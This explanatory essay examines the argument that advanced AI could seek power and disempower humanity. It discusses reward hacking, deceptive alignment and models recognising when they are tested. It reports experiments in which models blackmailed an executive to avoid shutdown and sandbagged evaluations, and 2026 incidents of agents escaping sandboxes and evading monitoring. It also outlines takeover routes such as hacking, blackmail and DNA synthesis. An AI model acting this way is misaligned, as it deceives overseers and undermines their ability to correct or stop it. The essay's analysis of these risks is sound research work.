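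He makes a similar complaint about the theorem. Suppose he could help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the values he places on these four outcomes would make him a criminal. But his preference for helping her isn't luck, because he didn't get his values at random. Developers don't assign an AI's values at random either, so what most rearrangements would favor tells us little about a trained system.

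Thorstad also changes the decision tree by replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents would now choose Dreamland over the rooms, so we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would treat Dreamland much like being off, then counting states is not a good way to predict what clever agents do.

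This seems right as a criticism of the counting, but it weakens the informal argument less. An agent that wants to build factories can't build them from Dreamland or after a shutdown, however many states Dreamland contains. Shutdown is bad for that agent because it can't reach any of the states it wants afterwards.

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random. She can care about the whole course of events, including what she does along the way. If she most wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, she may not want to stop to conquer humanity. In any one-off choice between two options, her desires are just as likely to favor one as the other. When there are more options or later decisions, Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He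 finds no general bias toward survival, resources or technology.

These biases may also be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three options, Sia has about a 38% probability of picking the one that leaves least to chance, compared with one in three if she had no bias. The bias toward more choices doesn't obviously threaten anyone, since a world without active humans might offer fewer choices. Gallow accepts one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goals.

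In comments on a draft, Gallow wrote that anyone who objected should challenge how he spread probabilities over Sia's desires, and he asked critics which distribution they would use instead. One reason to use a different distribution is that a trained agent's desires won't be random. If a company trains an agent to finish long projects, the agent will probably care how they turn out, and anything that stops it from working will get in the way. The agent is therefore more likely than Sia to have a reason to avoid shutdown, but training also gives the company a chance to instill scruples like those that keep Thorstad from robbing banks.

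Tarsney tries to preserve what is true in the original idea. He models agents that care only about final outcomes, and generates their goals at random to represent our ignorance of them. He finds that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals. But he also proves that we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants, and in those cases instrumental convergence predicts nothing. For example, one option might bring a lot of money and another a lot of political influence, and which is worth more depends on the agent's goal.

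Tarsney's version of the argument is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever an agent wants, it will do at least as well if it can bring about any outcome as it would with fewer outcomes to choose from. So this version may be quite useful for predicting what an agent that could take over the world would do, which is the kind of agent the argument is about, even if it is of little use for one that books flights. Tarsney doesn't endorse the whole argument, because he thinks it is unclear whether reliably removing bad tendencies from AI will be hard.

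The usefulness of power is therefore a reason for concern, but a weak basis for estimating the probability that an AI system would seek it. Thorstad is right that an agent with decent values could see that power is useful and still decline to take it. Whether a trained system would have such values depends on its training.

### How training could produce the wrong goals

Developers can't write down everything they want, so they often train a system on a proxy, something they can measure that usually goes along with what they want. When OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, it rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent found that it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly, even while crashing and catching fire. Carlsmith describes another system, trained on human ratings of how well it grasped an object, that learned to place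 its hand so that it only looked to the human as if it was grasping the object.

Deployed systems have done this too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes health-screening software that used the predicted cost of a patient's care to estimate how sick the patient was. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, so the software rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic conditions.

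Failures like these are usually easy to fix once someone notices them. Carlsmith expects fixing them to get harder, because people value advanced AI partly for finding solutions they wouldn't have thought of. They can't check in advance that an unexpected solution will account for everything the proxy left out. If people rate work they can't fully understand, a system can also earn good ratings by misleading them. One study that Hadshar cites found that when the specified goal was wrong, more capable agents strayed further from the intended one, sometimes suddenly.

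Thorstad thinks language models have weakened this argument, because a system that understands what people mean doesn't need a perfectly worded instruction. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives tumors to every living person to run more trials. Thorstad put that plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused on the grounds that the point of curing cancer is to end suffering.

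Carlsmith agrees that such understanding would help, but he says the hard part is getting a system to pursue what people want. A system could explain what people want without pursuing it, just as a con artist can explain why fraud is wrong. GPT-4o's answer shows that it has the right concept, but a model's account of what it would do is fairly weak evidence of what it would do with real power. Still, it may be easier to train a system to care about something it already understands, so the old stories about overly literal machines probably overstate the problem.

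Even a perfect measure of good behavior might not be enough, because a system selected for its behavior can score perfectly while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Carlsmith borrows an example in which developers train an AI to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The AI may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, which works in training but fails when the arrow is somewhere else.

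Evolution is the usual comparison, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on it heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people mostly want things that used to go along with that, such as sex and status, and they use birth control. Similarly, in a simulation by Ackley and Littman, trees protected creatures from predators, and the creatures evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them.

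Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect search to produce AI systems with the wrong goal. The wrong goal may be simpler than the right one, or give the system faster feedback. Many different goals would also give a strategically aware system a reason to behave well in training, so that developers release it, and in only a few of those cases would the system actually want to behave well. But he also thinks the systems that perform best might be the ones that really do want what their developers are measuring. He says it is an open empirical question how often search produces the wrong goal.

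Thorstad doubts that the known examples tell us much about advanced systems. Most involve very simple agents in narrow environments, and a model that has learned from text on nearly every subject is much less likely to confuse an arrow with an exit. No example comes close to a system that would sacrifice humanity for its goal. This is a good point about severity, although we were very unlikely to have seen such an extreme example by now.

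Developers have options besides getting a system's goals exactly right. They could train systems to care only about the short term, which leaves less time for acquired power to become useful. They could build an AI cancer researcher that is no good at hacking or persuasion. They could control what a system can do, much as a company might hire a contractor without giving them access to its bank account. Carlsmith thinks some mix of these might well work. But he worries that people will want AI to run factories and companies over many years, and that keeping a system weak is a poor long-term plan when everyone has strong incentives to make it stronger.

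### Why passing a test may prove little

Developers usually test a product to find out whether it is safe. Testing is less reliable if the product can detect that it is being tested. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a system with unintended goals behaves well in training and testing because doing so will help it achieve those goals later. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops behaving well a "treacherous turn".

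Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, ran into a primitive version of the problem while simulating evolution. He wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating while they were in it. They had no understanding of what Ofria wanted, and selection alone was enough to produce the trick. (He then made the test harder to recognize, and they evolved a way around that too.)

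Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new system has dangerous goals, and a safe system would always pass their test. If a dangerous system can't recognize the test, it passes only 10% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 2%:

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.024

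Now suppose a dangerous system recognizes the test nine times out of ten and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It will pass 91% of the time, and the same formula gives a probability of about 18.5% that a system that passes is dangerous. The developers learn almost nothing from a pass, although the test result looks the same as before.

To deceive its developers like this, a system needs a goal that extends beyond the test, some understanding of its situation, and enough skill to avoid mistakes. Developers may be able to catch it by examining its internal workings or searching for inputs that expose a bad goal. Carlsmith says it is a further question whether real systems will behave this way.

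### What premise 3 compares

Deception matters for premise 3 because Carlsmith's comparison includes only systems that are "attractive to deploy". A system that steals from its customers on the first day is excluded, however easy it is to build, because nobody will want to use it. The premise therefore depends on how much harder it is to build a system that behaves well everywhere it matters than one that behaves well wherever anyone has checked.

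The premise is false if making a system safe takes two more months, because developers will probably do the work, but true if it takes ten more years. Carlsmith expects some extra difficulty because safety is an additional requirement, just as it is harder to build a plane that flies reliably in bad weather than one that only flies.

He also gives reasons to think the gap will be wider for AI than for planes. Engineers understand the physics of a plane, while developers don't understand in much detail how their models work. An AI system might also try to look safer than it is, which a plane can't do. And aviation became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes, whereas a system that can copy itself and gather power may be more like an escaped virus, which gets harder to contain as it spreads.

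But companies have to do a good deal of alignment work to have something to sell, because an agent that ignores instructions isn't much use. That work should fix the failures customers can see, but companies have much less commercial reason to fix a failure that would appear only when a system had a real chance to escape control. Carlsmith guesses that it will be very difficult to build APS systems that would never seek unintended power under any possible circumstances. He finds it harder to judge how difficult it will be to prevent this behavior in the circumstances that actually arise, since developers can influence those too.

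### What experiments have found

Hadshar's review for the research group AI Impacts records how little direct evidence there was in 2023. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but only sparse and debatable examples of systems learning the wrong goal from training. There were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking. She interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, and several said experiments accounted for only a small part of their concern.

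Researchers have since tried to produce such behavior on purpose. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put sixteen models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did in 80%.

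The set-up arguably invited blackmail. The researchers had closed off most of the harmless ways to avoid the shutdown and made the affair impossible to miss. They acknowledged this, and they knew of no similar case in real use. A model trained on many thrillers might simply have been continuing the story.

One result counts somewhat against the explanation that the model was only playing a part. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. If it had only been playing a part, we might expect more blackmail in the runs it took to be tests. But what a model writes about its situation isn't a reliable guide to what it believes. At most, the experiment shows that these models could take harmful steps to avoid replacement,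 and it doesn't measure how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, studied covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. In one test, a model found a document saying that developers wouldn't release it if it did too well on chemistry questions, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. The researchers then trained models to reason about principles against deception before acting. Across a range of new tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

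Some of this improvement may have come from the models getting better at spotting tests rather than becoming more honest. After training, they mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. The researchers couldn't say how much of the improvement it explained.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Spotting a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted, and it doesn't show that a model would behave differently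 as a result. But deceptive alignment requires this ability, among others, and models already had a good deal of it in 2025.

The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is different because nobody had written a story for the model to act out. It looks more like the boat race than a bid for power, so it supports the argument about proxies better than the argument about instrumental convergence.

Developers have also assessed their own models and found the risk to be low. In a pilot sabotage report published in October 2025, Anthropic concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". This is compatible with the model's frequent blackmail in the experiment, since a model can behave badly in a contrived scenario without having any lasting goal of its own.

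Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and reached it before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Its reasons were that it was moderately confident the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it thought the model wasn't capable enough to carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. The second reason weakens as models improve. The case for low risk then has to rest on what developers know about a system's goals, and much of that knowledge comes from tests the system may be able to recognize.

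## Whether failures would be corrected, and whether losing control would be a catastrophe

A system that has fooled its testers still has to take power from people who may notice and stop it. Carlsmith gives a 65% probability to premise 4, the trillion dollars of damage, and 40% to premise 5, the permanent loss of power, which multiply to 26%. So even if people can build APS systems, want to build them, and find safe ones much harder to make, he thinks humanity will probably keep control until at least 2070.

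### How the damage could reach a trillion dollars

If engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, we would expect people to give up flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Carlsmith thinks we should expect something similar with AI unless there is a reason not to. Companies have strong financial reasons to avoid accidents. A cleaning robot that sometimes killed the cat would be hard to sell, and the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

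But caution is harder when a dangerous system is also very useful. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees smarter than people, which will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. The scientists keep them in a laboratory at first, but a pandemic creates enormous pressure to use the chimps' vaccine. Politicians who refuse their advice lose to politicians who take it. The chimps don't care about helping anyone, and as people rely on them for more jobs, some of those jobs will give them a chance to get more food by taking power.

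Each decision to use the chimps might make sense for the person making it, because most of the risk falls on other people, as with carbon emissions, and one more user may add very little to it. Premise 4 covers the combined damage from all misaligned systems, so no single failure has to cause close to a trillion dollars of damage. Over time more groups will probably be able to build APS systems, and even if most are careful, some won't be.

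Competition doesn't always ruin safety, though. Drug companies compete to be first to market without obviously racing to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. Carlsmith gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly because of pressures like these and partly because the systems may be too limited to do so much harm. He also expects a good number of smaller failures first, so premise 4 would be true only if people responded to them inadequately.

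### Warning shots and the response to them

These smaller failures are warning shots, which are harmful but survivable and can alert people to the danger before a larger failure. Weaker systems are worse at judging what they can get away with, so they will probably sometimes try to gain power and get caught. An early warning shot is better than a late one because the system is easier to stop and researchers have more time to learn from the failure.

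Suppose a bank's AI agent starts moving money into accounts that it controls. For this failure to make the world safer, someone has to notice the missing money, and investigators have to trace the theft to the agent's objectives rather than to a hacker or a coding error. The developer then has to fix the problem, or a regulator has to force it to. Other developers and banks have to adopt the fix before their own agents do something worse. If all this happens, the next agents will face better defenses, and the next failure will start the process again. Carlsmith calls this a corrective feedback loop.

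Concealment could keep people from noticing failures and correcting them. A more capable agent can better predict what people will catch, so banks might see fewer thefts even though the agents' objectives were as bad as before. An agent with long-term goals might also behave well for years after its release and act only once some other disruption had improved its chances. There may be no long period of clumsy attempts to gain power, because the awareness a system needs to see the value of power could be much the same as what it needs to avoid getting caught.

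People can also draw the wrong lesson from the failures they notice. If newer models stopped stealing, the bank might conclude that the old one stole because it was stupid, and that making models more intelligent fixes misbehavior.

Even when people understand the cause, a repair may treat only the symptom. In Carlsmith's example, a system penalized for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its trainers would detect, and the penalties give it more information about which lies those are. A proper repair could also be expensive. Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system an "alignment tax". A bank that uses the safe system may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to use it.

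Climate change shows how slowly the world can respond to a threat. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior government officials began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem. Carlsmith finds the comparison sobering, although he notes that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it.

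Other precedents are more encouraging, because societies do sometimes give up a technology that many people had reasons to want. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power, probably less than they should have. People have mostly chosen not to clone humans. Carlsmith would also have predicted in 1950 that nuclear weapons would spread and be used far more by 2021 than they were.

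Correcting a failure depends at every stage on how much time there is. A company can recall a product within days, but a law or treaty may take years. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, developers might release the next generation before anyone had fixed the last one.

### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

Some critics of the case for existential risk think humanity will have so many chances to intervene that we needn't expect it to miss them all. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this view from popular writing and call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Slightly shortened, it goes:

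1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
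4. Therefore, people can prevent an existential catastrophe by making appropriate decisions at these points.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version when he wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips, and would therefore want to preserve us at least until the economy was fully automated. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of malicious use.)

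Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would be much use after superintelligence arrives. Such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and hack into weapons systems. It could hide copies of itself, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but it requires people to recognize the danger in advance and agree to stop. Models have surprised their developers with new abilities, and the tools for examining their inner workings can give plausible but false explanations. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

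The reply about late checkpoints relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually everything will win almost any contest. But an APS system only has to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and Carlsmith warns against sliding from "better than human" to "arbitrarily capable". A system that is brilliant at hacking might still need chips from factories that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. It would also face the defenses available at the time, which other AI systems might help to run. Late checkpoints could therefore work quite well against the first dangerous systems, even if they wouldn't work against a superintelligence.

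A bigger problem is that the argument concludes only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees with that, but premise 5 depends on whether people will prevent one.

Having several checkpoints is also less reassuring if they would fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, each with a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system (an invented number). If they fail independently, the chance that the system gets past all of them is only about 3%:

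0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

But if a race between companies would make all five checkpoints fail together, the chance could be close to 50%. Competition could plausibly affect the decisions to build a system, give it resources and automate the economy, while concealment could affect the decisions to trust it and to shut it down. Because the checkpoints share weaknesses, they probably give much less protection than the first calculation suggests.

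### The pauses of 2026

The evidence from 2023 is also out of date, because in 2026 two leading developers did stop some of their work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, when it announced these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

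Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI reported that these decisions brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) thought the computing costs of investigating the hack alone were probably between $4 million and $15 million. These costs are a kind of alignment tax, and OpenAI accepted them without waiting for a new law. It also had a reputational reason to act, because its agents had just broken into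 another business.

*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary from September, points out that each company paused only the parts of its work it couldn't trust, and that both were still releasing new models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause a positive sign. She describes pacing as developers taking as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees developers will take that time, especially under market pressure.

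#### How well the companies noticed and repaired failures

Anthropic started looking for its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic also says that by spring it was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems. Even so, human reviewers dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company was looking for this problem and had the authority to stop, but it still couldn't keep up.

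To find out what had caused the misbehavior, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is fairly good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behavior. It doesn't prove that rewarding cheating caused the summer's incidents, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause.

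OpenAI's earlier measures didn't prevent another escape. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company caught the escape and again paused training of its most capable models. It then set teams of AI agents to attack its defenses. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

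On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

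It is also unclear who decides when to stop. If OpenAI's staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) described this pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's August account, people have to decide to pause. A person with a deadline may be less likely than an automated system to stop an expensive training run.

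#### Whether the response has spread

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of making sure problems get fixed. This resembles a system for finding and correcting failures inside each company. But the accord is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it adds no new regulatory requirements.

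The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies will meet to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair when companies can choose who examines them. The government may yet do more, as a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

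None of the accord's commitments is an agreement to slow down together. Anthropic distinguishes between one company choosing to put safety before speed and an arrangement that stops rivals from racing each other. It wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable arrangement of this kind "as soon as possible". Meanwhile, each company largely judges for itself whether to slow down. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work when it finds the risk unacceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the safety goals in Anthropic's latest policy are public but are not hard commitments.

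So the events of 2026 are evidence against the view that AI companies will ignore every warning, but they are weaker evidence about premise 5. The training pauses lasted days or weeks, they followed visible and embarrassing failures, and the companies could see a way to resume. We don't know whether a company would stop for two years because of a danger that researchers suspected but couldn't demonstrate, while a rival carried on. The pauses also didn't test what happens when a system is capable enough to resist the people trying to correct it.

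### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Premise 6 is that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives it a 95% probability, but the superforecasters who reviewed his report gave it 40%. A person could accept the first five premises and still reject the conclusion, because a future that humans don't control might be good.

For example, the AI systems that replaced us might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or have preferences that they satisfy. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe allows for successors to *Homo sapiens*, so this outcome wouldn't necessarily count as one. Or AI systems might share enough of our values to govern us kindly. People could then keep their homes, friendships and much of their personal freedom, an outcome that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't count as an existential catastrophe.

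Some people go further and expect any sufficiently intelligent being to discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason for optimism, because a system can understand what people call right without caring about it. He finds it harder to judge whether intelligent agents might learn to cooperate for strategic reasons. But he wouldn't want to depend on such cooperation if AI systems were much more powerful than humans, since they might have little to gain from being nice to us.

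Sharing power is another possibility. If an AI had copied itself so widely that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet, they might prefer to make a deal with it. As long as the deal lasted, humans would still have some control over their future, so premise 5 would be false and premise 6 wouldn't apply. Carlsmith doubts that the deal would be stable, because a system that had seized some power would probably have reasons to seek more.

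He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI. Advanced systems might deserve moral concern and even political rights, and he accepts that sharing power with them may ultimately be right. But he objects to having this imposed on us by systems we have lost control of. He wants people to make that choice themselves once they have had time to understand what is at stake.

That is a good reason to avoid a takeover, but it doesn't quite show that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith defines one as a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to civilization, and a future imposed on us could still turn out well. The way these systems would have gained power is a better reason to assign a high probability to catastrophe. By this stage of the argument, misaligned systems have done more than a trillion dollars of damage and overcome any efforts to stop them,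 and we wouldn't expect benevolent systems to behave that way.

Modest optimism about AI successors isn't enough to reject premise 6 either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a future under human control is worth 100, and that after a takeover there is a 30% chance that the AI systems create something equally good and a 70% chance that they create nothing of value. The expected value falls from 100 to 30, which still seems a large enough loss to count as an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition that Greaves prefers. To reject the premise on this definition, someone would have to think that the chance of a good outcome was much higher than 30%, or that humans would use the future so poorly that little value would be lost if they lost control of it.

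## Risk models in which control is lost suddenly

Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed the best-known account of how AI could take power from people. It begins with Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI until one system, or a group of systems working together, is far ahead of everyone else. If the lead is large enough for complete world domination, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, the system or group acts before people can respond. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls catastrophes that come as one abrupt event "decisive".

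Bostrom's treacherous turn would come at this point, once the system no longer needed to hide. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes one way it could gain physical power. The system emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, then uses payment or deception to get someone to mix the contents of the vials. The mixture forms a primitive machine that can build better machines. The details may well be wrong, but this risk model requires some route from computers to physical power.

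### Which assumptions are optional

| Assumption | Does a sudden takeover need it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | No | Systems that improved slowly could still act all at once |
| A single leading system | No | Many systems could leave humans without power between them |
| Concealed intentions | Usually | A system that people can still stop has to hide, but an overwhelmingly strong one doesn't |
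| Physical means of taking control | Yes | People control weapons, factories and power supplies until something takes these from them |

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, though people now often call one fast if it lasts months. Carlsmith points out that a takeoff can be fast without breaking earlier trends or putting one developer far ahead. It also needn't come from AI improving AI, since a sudden increase in available computing power could cause one too. His own argument doesn't assume a fast takeoff or any of these other conditions.

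Faster AI progress can still turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two companies improve their systems at the same pace and one is three months ahead. If efficiency doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 19% more efficient than its rival's. If it doubles every month, they are eight times as efficient. Even that lead might not be enough to dominate the world, and the rival could steal the better system.

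According to Carlsmith, a system could gain the physical means to take control by hacking into automated factories and weapons, buying or stealing computing power, or paying, persuading and blackmailing people to work for it. Threats of retaliation may not deter an attacker with no territory and many backup copies. But humans would have an advantage too, because the world's infrastructure suits them.

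### A growth equation for self-improvement

Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why this doesn't follow. They use A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. If the number of human researchers and computer chips stays fixed, a simple version of their model is:

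dA/dt = k × A^E

The left side is how fast A improves, and k sets the starting speed. E measures the strength of the feedback. When A rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about E%. More capable AI does more research, which raises E, but researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, which lowers it.

The percentage growth rate is the speed divided by A, so it falls if E is below 1, stays constant if E is exactly 1, and rises if E is above 1. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before.

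| Doubling | Months if E = 0.5 | Months if E = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 3 |
| Total | 135 | 34 |

AI helps to improve AI in both columns, but a 32-fold improvement takes more than eleven years in one and less than three in the other. Knowing that AI contributes to its own development is therefore not enough to predict how quickly it will improve.

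If the times in the right-hand column kept shrinking, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, which is impossible for any real system. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each pass through the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay before an improvement makes research more productive, and allows for some of the potential gain to be lost.

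Progress can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so Ord's result is less comforting than it may sound. Suppose each doubling of efficiency needed a new model, and nobody could train and test one in under three months. Doubling times would stop shrinking after the fifth doubling, but efficiency would still rise sixteenfold every year.

### Where the measurements stand

By August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Yet Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

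These two findings are compatible, because the share of work that AI does can rise very quickly while the overall pace rises much less. Suppose a project involves a fixed amount of work and AI does 26% of it instantly. People still have to do the other 74%, so the project goes at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This limit is rough, since AI may also help people with their share, and some of what it does may be extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

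The kind of work AI does also matters. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* reports that Anthropic distinguishes between running an experiment that people have defined and deciding what is worth researching, and that the company says it doesn't yet have a system that could develop its own successor unaided. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

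Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, and follow a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency around the loop:

1. The improvement raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.
2. The better model adds to the company's research effort, by an amount that nobody has measured well.
3. A 1% increase in research effort eventually produces about a 1% increase in efficiency. They infer this from efficiency and research effort each having roughly tripled every year.

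Without more people or chips, progress accelerates only if the 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of more than 1%. Each point on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%, because 0.065 × 15 is about 1.

They estimate the real figure at no more than about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. They treat this as an upper limit because they think the staff's answers were very likely too high.

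This suggests that AI progress can't yet sustain its own acceleration, but the margin is small. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure. They also think the real figure has been rising, because a better model adds more to research once it can do much of the work. Their result is therefore a poor basis for confidence about the next two years, though it describes the last two reasonably well.

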